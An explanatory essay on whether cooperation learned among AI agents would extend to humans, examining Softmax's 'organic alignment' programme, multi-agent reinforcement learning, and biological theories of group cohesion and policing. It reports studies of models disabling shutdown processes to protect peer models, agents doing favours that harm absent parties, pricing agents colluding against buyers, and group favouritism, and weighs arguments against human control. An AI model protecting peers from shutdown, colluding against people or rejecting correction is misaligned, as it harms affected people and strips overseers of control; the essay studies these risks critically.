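# Whether Cooperation Learned Among AI Agents Extends to Humans

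## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a system that takes actions over many steps to reach a goal, such as writing a program or planning a day's deliveries. Developers increasingly run agents in teams, and some train the members of a team together. Agents trained together can learn to help one another. It is still an open question whether they would also help people, who took no part in the training.

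Suppose a delivery company trains two agents together in a simulator. One plans routes, the other draws up the drivers' shifts, and the company scores both on the number of parcels that arrive on time. Over thousands of runs, the agents learn to help each other. The shift agent frees a van when the route agent falls behind, and the route agent shortens a round when shifts are tight. The simulated drivers never tire. The company then uses the agents with real drivers. One evening the route agent is running late and asks the shift agent for an extra hour from a driver who has already worked eleven. The shift agent routinely granted such requests in training, but granting this one would harm the driver. Harm of this general kind has already occurred in tests of agents built on language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026)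 found that 43.7% of the favours agents completed on tasks containing a trap harmed an absent team.

There are two competing predictions about what agents learn from joint training. One is that they acquire a general disposition to cooperate, which begins with their training partners and widens until it includes humans. *Scaling alignment*, the mission statement of the research lab Softmax, takes this view. The lab hopes for "organic alignment", in which individuals come to share the goal of their group's flourishing, as cells in a body do. It intends its agents to align in small groups, then at larger scales, and finally with humans.

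The opposing prediction is that the agents will form a cohesive group with its own interests, and that humans will remain outside it. A commenter on *alignment first intelligence later*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the lab's approach, warned that such agents might come to see humans as parasites on their group.

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) gave reasons that bear on both predictions. Skill at cooperation can harm those the cooperators exclude, as when sellers in an auction collude on prices. Still, they proposed that large and broadly distributed gains in this skill tend to improve overall welfare. They argued that cooperation by definition benefits the cooperators, while harm to outsiders is a side effect, and that large cooperative structures have historically done better than small parasitic ones. If agents become much better at cooperating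 with each other but no better at cooperating with people, the gains are not broadly distributed.

### How agents learn to cooperate

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps states to actions, so that actions which lead to more reward become more frequent. The usual target is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

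r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. The designer chooses the reward. If a driver's exhaustion never affects the reward, it pushes the policy neither toward nor away from exhausting the driver.

In multi-agent training, an agent's reward depends on what other learning agents do. Each agent is part of the others' environment, which changes as they all learn. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that this is an advantage, because partners and rivals keep giving an agent experience it would never get alone. But two agents trained this way can also develop habits that work only with each other.

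Laboratories have begun to apply reinforcement learning to teams of language models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys this work. Its clearest public example is Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot trained to direct up to 100 sub-agents through 1,500 coordinated steps. Its successor, K2.6, raised those figures to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell coding tools that run agents in parallel, but as of May 2026 they had not publicly disclosed whether they use reinforcement learning to train the agents to coordinate.

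What agents learn from one another depends on how far their interests agree. A game, in this sense, is a situation where each player's result depends on the others' choices. Dafoe and colleagues place games on a spectrum from pure common interest, where whatever raises one player's payoff raises everyone's, to pure conflict, as in chess. Mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, make up the wide range between these extremes.

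The delivery agents share a single score, so they play a game of common interest. If the company scored each agent on its own work, the game would become mixed-motive. Suppose an agent that helps loses 1 point and the other agent gains 3. In the table below, the shift agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Route agent helps | Route agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Shift agent helps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
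| **Shift agent refuses** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The route agent and the shift agent each score one point more by refusing to help, whatever the other does. Yet both score more when both help than when both refuse. A defector is an agent that accepts the 3 points from the other's help but never gives up 1 point to help.

Repetition can change the calculation. Suppose the route agent helps until the first refusal and then never helps again. The shift agent collects 2 points a round if it always helps, worth 2/(1 − γ) in total. If it refuses at once, it collects 3 points and nothing afterwards. Always helping is at least as good as refusing at once when γ is 1/3 or more. Self-interest alone can therefore sustain unbroken help, and the table has no entry for the driver.

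### Four things "cooperation" can mean

A shift agent that does a thousand favours in the simulator could have learned coordination skill, conditional reciprocity, loyalty to a group or concern for anyone affected. Any of these would produce the same favours, so an observer might conclude that the agent has learned to cooperate without knowing which of these it learned.

Coordination skill is the ability to work well with a partner who wants the same result. It implies no concern for that partner. The shift agent frees a van because free vans raise the score. A human dispatcher who takes over the routes also wants the parcels delivered, but does not send the signals the shift agent has learned to read, so the two work together less well. Research on cooperative games has repeatedly found this problem. Strouse, McKee and colleagues report in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that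 standard methods produce agents that adapt too closely to their training partners and do poorly with humans. Agents can also struggle with a new task. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) report in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that agents trained to cooperate on one task fail on others that closely resemble it. Better coordination skill would help the dispatcher but not the tired driver, who is not a partner in the task.

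Conditional reciprocity means helping only those who help in return. The route agent can return a favour tomorrow, but the driver has no vans to free or rounds to shorten, so a pure reciprocator has no reason to spare the driver the extra hour.

Researchers have studied one such case in pricing software, where buyers are the outsiders. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of simple agents to set prices in a simulated market with two sellers. Each agent kept a table of how profitable each of 15 prices had been after every combination of previous prices. The agents could not communicate, yet their prices settled about two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the level a monopolist would choose. When the experimenters forced one agent to undercut the other for a single period, the rival also cut its price, and in 98%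 of pairs both then returned to their old pattern. Earlier researchers had interpreted this sequence as reward and punishment, and therefore as reciprocity.

Further tests contradicted that reading. Forcing an agent to raise its price, a friendly move between colluding sellers, set off the same price drop in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. The best possible deviation would have increased an agent's profit by 17.5% on average, so the supposed punishment did not deter. When the experimenters stopped all learning and matched agents from different training runs, the price excess fell by 80%. The agents had learned a habit that they did not carry to new partners, though buyers would still have paid higher prices while the original pair lasted. Something similar may happen at real petrol stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research in which German stations' margins rose after both firms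 in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

Loyalty to a group means favouring its members because they are members. A loyal shift agent would side with the route agent against the driver, and would do the same for an unfamiliar agent with its group's label. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested language models for this by sorting eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, each agent divided points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made single decisions in which it could also keep points for itself. The group label alone produced a bias of about 2 points out of 10. A record of the earlier rounds added 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and the bias extended to strangers who shared only the label.

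Most of this apparent loyalty was imitation of what the agents had read about their group's behaviour. Chen also wrote some of the records by hand. The bias almost vanished when the record showed even-handed members, and agents on all 15 models favoured the other side when the record showed members doing so. Three recent models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, split the points evenly after real rounds of play, though Astra took sides once it read an invented record of two polarised groups. In every case the agents were responding to text they read just before deciding. The game did not test whether months of joint training would have a similar effect, and no humans took part.

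Concern for anyone affected means giving weight to the welfare of everyone an action affects, including those who can offer nothing in return and belong to no team. Like loyalty, it leads to prosocial behaviour, which means giving something up to benefit another. Only an agent with this wider concern has a reason of its own to refuse the route agent's request.

Training may fail to separate concern from loyalty. Suppose the extra hour loses the shift agent 1 point, gains the route agent 3 and loses the driver 5. A loyal shift agent, which counts the route agent's gains as its own, computes 3 − 1 = 2 and grants the hour. An agent that also counts the driver's loss computes 3 − 1 − 5 = −3 and refuses. In the simulator the driver's loss was always zero, so both agents would have computed the same sum, taken the same actions and earned the same reward. More training there would therefore not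 separate them. If the agent ends up caring about the driver, the cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in what the underlying model learned from human writing before the team training.

### Why biology comes into it

The best-studied cases of cooperating units becoming one individual come from biology. The cells of an animal, for example, descend from cells that once lived and reproduced alone. In such a change, which biologists call a major transition, units that reproduced independently become parts of a new individual, and natural selection then acts on that individual as a whole. According to Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, selection favours cooperation among the parts when their success depends on the group's, new ways of passing information coordinate them, and the group comes to suppress or channel internal conflict. Biologists have found that relatedness, policing and shared fate help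 hold such groups together, which gives anyone judging a training scheme specific things to look for. The comparison has limits, since developers can copy, edit and retrain agents in ways that no cell lineage experiences. It also gives some cause for concern, because competition between groups plausibly drove the major transitions, as Dafoe and colleagues point out, and the close cooperation among a wolf's cells does not make the wolf cooperate with deer.

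### What evidence would favour each outcome

Evidence that agents trained only with each other help humans, even when helping puts the agents at a disadvantage and brings them nothing in return, would support the prediction of a general disposition to cooperate. The agents should also refuse a fellow agent's request when granting it would leave a person worse off. Seeing this behavior after multi-agent training would not be enough, because developers already train most language models to be considerate towards people, and a model may have learned the behavior then. Researchers therefore need to compare the same model before and after multi-agent training.

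Such a test also has to vary whether the agent believes it is dealing with a human. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), agents favoured their own group over another group of agents, and the bias weakened when the experimenters told them the other group was human. The bias could persist when the agents had reason to doubt that the other group was human. A test that tells the agent it is dealing with a human may therefore measure a rule about how to treat humans rather than how the agent behaves without one.

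The main signs of a collective would be that agents protect one another in defiance of instructions, extend that protection to unfamiliar agents, and do so at people's expense. Some of this behaviour already exists. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models in its main list acted to keep another model from being shut down, for instance by disabling the shutdown process, although nobody had told them to. The behaviour was stronger towards peers that had been cooperative, with rates of up to 99%. These models had only read about past dealings with the peer, so the finding does not show that joint training causes such protection or makes it worse. Protecting a peer also does not show that the agents form a collective with its own interests. That would require evidence that they jointly pursue an aim nobody assigned, and keep pursuing it after some of them have been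 replaced.

Both predictions could be wrong. If the delivery agents had learned only a habit specific to their pair, as the pricing agents did, their cooperation would collapse as soon as the company replaced one of them with an unfamiliar agent. They would have no general disposition to extend to the driver and no lasting group from which to exclude the driver. While the original pair stayed in service, the driver could still end up working the twelfth hour.

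## The proposal that agents align with each other first and with humans later

Softmax bases its research on the hope that cooperation among AI agents can extend to people. Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch and former interim chief executive of OpenAI, founded the lab in 2025 with the engineer David Bloomin, according to Deep Tech Week's company profile *Softmax*.

### From small groups to humans

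*Align to flourish*, the mission statement of the lab Softmax, defines alignment between individuals as sharing fundamental goals. Organic alignment is one way they come to share these goals, and it arises among individuals who depend on one another and take on different roles in their group. A liver cell and a muscle cell, for example, do different work, but both help the same animal survive. Softmax argues that the group eventually becomes a new individual, with goals that nobody could work out by adding up the goals of its parts.

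Many AI researchers use "alignment" differently. They call a system aligned when it tries to do what its developer or operator wants, so alignment is always with a person. Under Softmax's definition, two agents can be fully aligned with each other while neither gives any weight to a person's interests. For example, the route agent and the shift agent could be aligned with each other even when they send a tired driver out for a twelfth hour.

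Softmax plans to start with small groups of agents that learn in simple simulated worlds, where each agent has to find its role while the others are still finding theirs. If this works, Softmax expects each group to become a larger and more capable agent. These larger agents then learn by interacting with each other, and the lab repeats the cycle until the agents can reach organic alignment with humans. In the delivery company, the route agent and the shift agent would merge into a single agent that runs a depot. Several depots would then merge into a regional network, which would eventually learn to share a goal with its drivers and customers.

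Merging would overcome a limit on the size of close-knit groups. According to *The Topology of Communities of Trust*, a philosophical paper, human communities that meet its demanding ideal of trust tend to have between three and fifteen members. If ten agents can act as one, ten such groups can become the ten members of a larger group, and ten of those larger groups can merge in the same way to unite a thousand agents.

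Aligning agents with humans is harder than the steps before it. A designer can make agents depend on each other by giving them a shared score, but the designer does not choose a human driver's goals. The driver may also depend on the agents far more than they depend on any one driver.

Softmax is optimistic because an agent whose partners keep changing cannot rely on fixed habits. It needs a general way of learning its place in a group, and that might work with people too. But an agent can work out what others want and fit in with them without having a motive to help them, as a skilled fraudster does.

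### What the agents would learn from one another

In *Red Button, Blue Button*, an essay for Softmax, Agarwal (2026) uses an online poll to explain the kind of training the lab has in mind. Everyone presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live. Pressing red guarantees a person's own survival, so in game theory terms it weakly dominates pressing blue, meaning that it is never worse for that person and is sometimes better. In a group of 100, though, everyone lives if 51 people press blue, but 49 people die if only 49 do. The best choice for someone who wants everybody to live therefore depends on what the others will do.

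Agarwal found that language models often chose blue when they answered quickly, and chose red more often when they reasoned at length or had been trained heavily on formal problems. He suggests that the quick answers repeat social habits learned from human writing, while training on mathematics and code teaches a model to reduce a problem to its payoffs. He does not treat the pattern as conclusive, because small changes in wording alter the answers. As a remedy, he proposes "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution", which would reward agents for reasoning well about other reasoners and for finding forms of cooperation that last even when incentives work against them.

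The same poll shows why training agents only with each other might not protect people. Suppose 100 agents play it together thousands of times. They all survive if they all learn to press the same button, red or blue, so survival alone gives them no reason to prefer either. Then ten people join and press blue. Everyone lives if the agents press blue too, but if they press red, the ten people die, even though the agents cooperate with one another as well as before.

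Agarwal's partial answer is that a good norm should be one that weaker agents can learn and that survives small mistakes. Blue meets the second condition better, since nearly half the players can get it wrong without anyone dying. Agents would have a reason to learn it if some players in training pressed blue by mistake and the survivors lost reward for each death. In that case, weaker players are protected because the designer chose to include them and to penalize survivors for their deaths. Agarwal acknowledges the danger to people at the end of his essay, where he observes that humans may someday be "the vulnerable cooperators".

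### The case against control

Softmax contrasts its approach with what it calls hierarchical alignment, in which an AI system obeys a person or a set of rules. Softmax argues that this works until the person or the rules are wrong, and that the more intelligent the system is, the more likely it is that the mistake lies with whoever is in charge. Control would then work worst on powerful systems, where people need it most. An organically aligned agent should instead get better at keeping itself aligned as it becomes more intelligent. *Media*, Softmax's list of talks and interviews, summarises Shear's position in a November 2025 podcast: a generally intelligent AI must be a teammate rather than a tool.

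Another reason Agarwal distrusts fixed rules is that values change. He points out that a hundred years ago, many people thought it obvious that good parents beat their children. An AI system that held people to the values of 2026 would make a similar mistake, so he wants systems that stay in contact with the process by which people debate and revise their values.

Shear has compared failures of organic alignment to cancer, in which some parts multiply and harm the whole, and failures of hierarchical alignment to coups, in which subordinates overthrow whoever is in charge. He accepts that his own approach has a drawback, because every member of the group has to align itself constantly and any step can go wrong.

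The argument against control is persuasive when the agent and the person want the same thing but the agent knows more. If the shift agent knows that a road has closed and the dispatcher does not, obeying the dispatcher wastes an hour. The argument is much weaker when they want different things. An agent that values parcels above drivers will get better at delivering parcels as it becomes more intelligent, and a rule that caps shifts at eleven hours protects the driver because the agent cannot set it aside. Softmax itself holds that agents start out unaligned by default. Until agents are aligned, people need a check that does not rely on the agents' goodwill.

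Critics also argue that control can improve as AI does, because people can use AI systems to help them supervise more capable ones. They add that engineers have only weak reason to prefer organic alignment on the grounds that evolution so often produced it, because evolution cannot design anything from the top down.

### What Softmax has built

The lab's first public test was a set of games. Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* presents them as a measure of how well an agent aligns with both AI systems and humans. The benchmark places each agent in randomly drawn teams and is meant to identify agents whose teams do better than others. The random draw guards against the weakness of the pricing agents described earlier, whose habits failed with unfamiliar partners.

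In the first game, Cogs vs Clips, agents called Cogs run a colony on an asteroid. They gather resources, manage energy and operate machinery together while fending off a hostile swarm, the Clips. They can communicate only through their movements and a few icons, such as a heart, so they have to infer what their teammates intend. The whole team receives one score, so the game rewards coordination skill whether or not the agents care about their teammates. The only outsiders are the Clips, and the agents do better by defeating them.

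Softmax said that it would later add human participants, along with games in which agents have to develop shared goals instead of receiving them. By the end of May 2026, it had retired the software package that contained the game. PyPI's *cogames* (2026), a notice on the main public index of Python software, directs users to a replacement called Coworld. The game was moved to a new package, and in August 2026 Softmax's *Observatory* listed it among 44 games for AI agents. Some of these are cooperative, such as one in which players stand on each other to get past obstacles, but many reward beating rivals. In Zero Sum, 16 agents play in teams of two, and the last surviving pair compete against each other in the finale.

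People now take part mainly as coaches. Softmax invites them to pair with a coding agent, build a player, enter it in a league and improve it after each match. The person and the coding agent both want a higher ranking, so the person is in a similar position to the dispatcher, who shares the agents' aim, and nobody is in the driver's position. Softmax also says the skills agents learn in the leagues "carry into the real world", but cites no test of this.

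One league does test how agents treat players whose interests differ from their own. In Softmax's *Ledger*, eight players meet in pairs over 14 rounds, each meeting every other player twice. Each player is a language model following a prompt written by an entrant. Fair play earns 6 coins, exploiting a partner earns 10 to 12, and being exploited earns nothing. Players can see one another's full records and post short public reviews of their partners.

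A player's score is the median of its 14 payoffs. Softmax chose the median to defeat cartels. Suppose one player lets another take 12 coins in both of their meetings, and the favoured player earns 6 in each of its other 12 meetings. The favoured player's average payoff rises to about 6.9, but its score stays at 6.

The median does not protect a minority from a larger group, however. Suppose five players treat each other fairly and exploit the remaining three. Each of the five gets 6 from each of its eight meetings inside the group and up to 12 from each of its six meetings outside it. Its median is 6, the same as if everyone had played fairly. Each of the three outsiders is exploited in ten of its 14 meetings, so its median is 0. Retaliation would not help the outsiders much, because the eight inside meetings would keep each group member's median at 6 even if members got less than 6 from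 their outside meetings.

Softmax also flags pairs that pay each other far more than they earn elsewhere. The five would escape this check while their exploitation succeeded, because they would earn more from the outsiders than from each other. Under this scoring rule, players could therefore score highly in Ledger while treating their own group fairly and exploiting outsiders, though Softmax does not report that any have done so.

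Another league encourages agents to develop a private language. The four players in Softmax's *Babel* start with 16 meaningless symbols and have 24 rounds to turn them into a language for describing coloured shapes. Such a language would help the agents coordinate, but a person who joined later would have to learn it.

None of these descriptions includes a test of whether agents that have aligned with each other go on to align with people. In October 2026 the lab published two essays by Bloomin and Shear on broader questions. According to the summaries in Softmax's *Essays and research*, "Origins of Trust" contrasts two theories of where trust in AI systems comes from, and "The Field of AI Alignment" surveys the main approaches, covering what each assumes, who funds it and where it is weakest. Neither summary mentions an experiment with human participants.

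### Would the agents need people?

The commenter who warned that agents might come to see humans as parasites took the comparison with living bodies seriously. A group that aims at its own flourishing has a reason to get rid of anything that uses its resources and gives little back. Agents might see humans that way because humans ask them for work, restrict what they may do and sometimes shut them down.

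Softmax defines organic alignment as growing out of mutual dependence, so one possible reply is that agents that depend on people have a reason to look after them. The lab's defenders add that the aim is a model that sees itself as part of human civilisation and, on reflection, wants that civilisation to flourish.

If AI agents protect people because they depend on them, the protection lasts only as long as the dependence. A delivery network that needs drivers has a reason to keep them fit to drive, but it loses that reason when the company buys driverless vans. Even while the network needs drivers, it can exhaust any one of them as long as enough others remain. A model that cared about people for their own sake would avoid both problems, but Softmax has yet to show that its training produces one.

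### Can anyone check the result?

Some critics want AI systems to follow a precise specification and to be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from the people responsible for them. They object that agents raised in simulated societies would do neither. Softmax's side agreed that the approach cannot make a model match a fixed specification, but argued that this is an advantage. It argued that any specification of good behaviour simplifies what is good, and will fail in situations far from those its writers had in mind. It also argued that telling the system to do whatever its owner wants is no safer, because owners can be confused or malicious. On this view, only a model that chooses to care about people can be safe in the long run.

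One critic answered that a model might come to endorse its specification on reflection, as people often endorse their own complicated or short-sighted drives. The same model could then both care and follow rules.

Giving up on a specification also makes a training scheme harder to judge in practice. An inspector can count how often an agent breaks a rule against twelfth hours, but it is much harder to count failures to care about the flourishing of the whole, especially if the inspector also needs to find out what the agent understands "the whole" to be.

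### Could the group stop a rogue member?

Shear's answer to cancer is that most members of the group must keep trying to stay aligned and must be good at it, and that something like an immune system must step in when one of them fails. He regards an AI system that tries to grow without limit as already cancerous, so the immune system would have to respond if a single agent tried to take over.

This defence works only if the group can stop rogue members in time. Suppose a group has 1,000 agents, each with an independent 1% chance of going rogue. If the group stops 99% of rogues, the chance that it fails to stop at least one is about 10%. If it stops 90%, the chance rises to about 63%. One critic has argued that when attacking is much easier than defending, such an immune system offers a false sense of security. Shear argues for the two-part defence from experience, because organic alignment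 has needed both parts to grow in scale. That is a reason to build both, but it does not cover a world in which a single successful attack is catastrophic. When an animal dies of cancer, other animals survive to continue the species, but people might not get a second attempt with a powerful group of agents.

### Was human kindness an accident?

Nate Soares, a writer and researcher on AI risk, challenges the idea that developing among other agents would make an AI kind. He argues that human kindness spread because it helped our ancestors form alliances and win trust, and so have more children, but that other traits could have served the same purpose. An agent might earn trust by building a record of honesty, making its reasoning easy for others to inspect, or merging completely with its allies.

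An agent that adopted some of its partners' goals might still not be kind in a way people would recognise. Soares points to the many details that evolution had to settle in humans, such as how long patience lasts and how to guard against cheats. People may feel empathy because they understand others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, which makes it painful to imagine another person's pain. An AI with a different internal design could learn something else from the same training.

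He also expects kindness to be fragile when an agent examines its own goals. Suppose an agent notices that it is kind to people in front of its camera but not to people far away. It could remove the inconsistency by becoming kind to everyone or by ceasing to be kind.

Optimists point out that ruthless people have not taken over the human population. People are good at detecting those who only pretend to care and often avoid dealing with them, so people benefit from sincerely caring about others. By the same reasoning, agents have an incentive to care about partners who can detect pretence and deal with someone else. They have much less incentive to care about drivers who never see their reasoning and cannot easily change jobs.

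A better reply to Soares is that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may pick up something like human kindness without repeating human evolution. The quick blue answers that Agarwal describes fit this idea. But the kindness would then come from the writing rather than from the agents' training with each other, and further training could weaken it. The shift towards red in models that reason at length may be an early sign of this, but it is weak evidence because pressing red harms nobody if everyone presses it.

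Softmax could also answer that cells, wolves and people all formed close groups by different routes, so organic alignment cannot depend on traits peculiar to human psychology. This supports the claim that agents could form such groups. It gives less reason to expect that those groups would treat outsiders well, because liver cells serve the same body without feeling kindness.

### Harm from a healthy group

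Cancers and coups both begin with members who turn against the group or its leaders, but a group can also harm people when all its members are loyal. Every agent in the delivery network might do its job, share the gains fairly among themselves and never try to seize control, and the drivers could still end up working twelve-hour shifts.

Agarwal acknowledges this history of cooperation and lists mass slavery, factory farming and cancer among its failures. The people who ran slave economies cooperated with one another in trade, finance and law. He also accepts that a world of many AI agents could get locked into group dynamics that are hard to steer.

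The immune system that Shear describes would not prevent this failure and could make it worse. A shift agent that refuses to approve the twelfth hour lowers its partner's score. It looks like a defector to the rest of the group, so members that punish defectors would punish the one agent protecting the driver. *The Topology of Communities of Trust* describes a related problem in human groups. Communities of trust can come to distrust outsiders and neglect the public good, partly through the same mechanisms that make them valuable to their members. The paper concludes that people can reduce these drawbacks but not eliminate them.

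Shear could reply that a network that exploits its drivers is still a cancer, with society as the body. The comparison is reasonable if agents and people already belong to a larger whole that can notice the harm and stop it. But in Softmax's plan, people join that whole only at the last step, and the agents become more capable at every step before it. The network may therefore no longer need its drivers' agreement by the time it has to negotiate with them.

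## Finding what holds the group together

Softmax expects a group of agents to become a single individual, as cells did when they first formed animals. Most groups never get that far, and biologists have studied why some do. Their findings help predict whether a team of agents will stay united when its members could gain by turning on each other, but they don't establish how the team would treat a driver or anyone else outside it.

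### When helping pays

A gene that makes an animal help others at its own expense ought to die out, because the helper leaves fewer offspring. Hamilton's rule, which takes its name from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, gives the condition under which helping spreads anyway:

r × b > c

Here c is what the helper loses and b is what the recipient gains, both counted in offspring. Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely than chance the two are to share a heritable trait. It is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings and 0 for random members of the population. If an animal gives up one offspring to help a full sibling, the sibling must gain more than two for the behavior to spread. Between clones, any gain above one is enough. A skin cell can therefore give up reproduction altogether, because the body's egg or sperm cells pass on the same genes.

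Young insects in a colony face a slightly different choice, between raising siblings and leaving to raise offspring. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, explains that when their mother mates with only one male for life, siblings and offspring are equally close kin, with an average r of 1/2, so relatedness favors neither choice. Natural selection then favors staying if the helper can raise even slightly more siblings than it could raise offspring by leaving.

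### Selfishness on a shared pasture

Hamilton's rule covers one favour at a time, but group members also compete continually for whatever they share. *Evolutionary Foundations of Cooperation and Group Cohesion* (Steven Frank, 2009) models this competition as a tragedy of the commons, in which each user gains by taking more of a resource, but overuse ruins it for everyone.

Imagine animals grazing a pasture. Each has a level of selfishness between 0 and 1. An animal's share of the grass is its own selfishness, I, divided by the group's average, G. The pasture's value falls as the average rises, so the animal's payoff is:

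W = (I/G) × (1 − G)

If every animal in a large herd has a selfishness of 0.5, each gets 0.5. One animal that moves to 0.6 gets 0.6, because it barely changes the average. If all the others follow, each gets only 0.4.

Relatedness changes this result because it means selfish animals tend to live among other selfish animals. If an animal's selfishness is x above the population average, its group's average is typically r × x above the population average, where r is relatedness. Suppose r is 0.5 and the population's average selfishness is 0.5. An animal at 0.6 lives in a group that averages 0.55, and gets (0.6/0.55) × 0.45, or about 0.491. An animal at 0.4 gets about 0.489. Animals at 0.5 get 0.5, which is more than either, so the population stays at 0.5.

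The same reasoning works for any r. At a selfishness of z, a small increase x gains the animal (1 − r)(1 − z)x/z through its larger share and loses it rx through damage to the pasture. Gain and loss are equal when

z = 1 − r

Clones therefore show no selfishness. Frank counts each animal as a member of its own group, so r among n strangers is 1/n rather than zero. Four strangers have an r of 0.25 and a selfishness of 0.75, and they destroy three quarters of the pasture's value.

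### What policing adds

Groups of strangers can still hold together if they police themselves. Policing is action by group members that removes the gain from selfish behaviour inside the group. In Frank's extended model, policing shares out a fraction a of the grass equally and leaves the rest open to competition. It also prevents the same fraction of the damage. If policing costs nothing, the selfishness that gets through is:

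z = (1 − a)(1 − r) / [r + (1 − a)(1 − r)]

For the four strangers, policing that removes 90% of the gain cuts selfishness from 0.75 to about 0.23 (0.075/0.325). It would have fallen to 0.075 if the animals had not reacted to the policing. They react by competing harder, because that is the only way to win more of the grass that remains open. The table shows how much harder they compete.

| Share of the gain removed (a) | Effort put into selfishness | Selfishness that gets through (z) | Value left in the pasture |
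|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 2.31 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 2.91 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Frank compares such a group to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure does no harm until someone brings it to the surface. If policing at 90% suddenly stopped, an effort of 2.31 would destroy the pasture more than twice over. A group of close relatives with an r of 0.77 and no policing would have the same selfishness of 0.23 and look the same from outside, but it has no hidden effort to release. An observer can tell the groups apart only by finding out what happens without policing.

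Partial policing also does little to reduce selfishness in large groups of strangers. With 100 members, r is 0.01, and removing 90% of the gain lowers selfishness only from 0.99 to 0.91. Policing would have to remove about 99.7% of the gain to lower selfishness to 0.23. These figures assume that competing has no direct drawback for the animal. *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank, 2003) adds such a drawback, and heavy policing can then make animals compete less, because much of their effort is wasted.

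Policing also reduces the success of the animal that does it. In the 2003 model, policing starts to spread only when r is below 1 − c, where c is now the fraction of its success an animal would lose by policing fully. If it would lose half, for example, policing spreads only where r is below 0.5. Close relatives already restrain themselves and have little to gain from policing. When members differ even slightly in strength, the strongest end up doing most of the policing and the weakest soon do none.

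Group members may also be tempted to leave punishment to others. *Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games* (Kaiping, Sluckin and Cox, 2015) models players who can pay into a common fund that grows and that everyone shares. Punishers also pay to fine defectors, who contribute nothing. A player who contributes but never punishes receives the same share without the expense of punishing, so punishers become rarer, and once they are gone, defectors take over. Cooperation did much better when the researchers split the population into separate groups linked by migration.

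### How living things keep their parts together

Honeybee workers police each other's reproduction. Workers do not mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Experiments by Ratnieks and Visscher showed that other workers can recognise and remove these eggs. Whether a worker gains by doing so depends on how many males the queen has mated with. On Frank's figures, a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/2, and her relatedness to another worker's sons is 1/4 + 1/(2n), where n is the effective number of mates. Workers therefore do better by letting each other breed when the queen has one mate, since the second figure is then 3/4, but by destroying each other's eggs when she has ten, since it falls to 0.3.

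Honeybee queens mate many times. Across species, workers rarely produce males where queens have several mates, but sometimes produce many where queens have only one. This pattern supports the explanation but does not show that policing makes colonies more productive. In 2003, Frank found no direct evidence that workers that cannot breed put the effort they save into the colony.

A fair lottery can also remove the gain from selfishness. Most animals carry two versions of each chromosome, and meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, normally gives each version an equal chance of being passed on. A gene that cannot improve those odds can spread only by helping the whole animal have more offspring. Some genes do bias the odds in their own favor, and harmful genes often spread along with them. Genes elsewhere in the animal then gain by suppressing the bias. The biologist Egbert Leigh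 compared these suppressing genes to a parliament that stops a small group from profiting at everyone else's expense.

Most animals also avoid much internal conflict by starting life as a single cell. All later cells descend from it, so they are clones except for new mutations. Cultivated plants that reproduce for generations from many-celled offshoots skip this single-cell stage and build up different mutations in different cell layers, according to a blog post from Oxford University Press (2018). Sexual reproduction sends the lineage back through one cell and restores high relatedness. Slime moulds risk more conflict because about 100,000 separate cells crawl together to form a stalk topped with spores, and only the spores reproduce. Researchers have found cheating strains that supply more than their share of the spores and less than their share of the stalk.

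Many animals also set aside the germ line, the cells that will produce eggs and sperm, early in development. A mutant cell elsewhere in the body may multiply, but it can no longer reach the next generation. Leo Buss argued that animals needed this separation because mutations would otherwise set cell lineages competing for a place in the germ line, but John Maynard Smith thought that an animal's cells were already similar enough because they all came from a single cell.

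Cancer is the conflict that remains between cells in the same body. A tumour usually dies with its host, so its cells gain nothing in the long run, but selection among cells inside the body works much faster than selection among bodies. Humans and mice have roughly the same incidence of cancer, although larger animals have more cells that can mutate and so should be at greater risk. Frank reports Leonard Nunney's explanation that larger and longer-lived animals evolved stronger controls on cell growth. Some of these controls make a faulty cell destroy itself. A cell's surroundings also matter. According to a workshop report in the National Research Council's *From single cells to tissue* (2015), researchers have seen tumour cells return to normal activity in the right environment.

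### When a group counts as an organism

David Queller and Joan Strassmann judge a group by how much its parts cooperate and how much they conflict. In *Beyond society* (2009), they define an organism as a group whose parts cooperate almost unanimously and have almost no conflicts. Both measures are needed, because cattle on a vast pasture may have no conflict and still do nothing for each other. Insect workers may raise the colony's young together while some try to produce sons and others stop them, as Strassmann and Queller describe in *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms* (2007).

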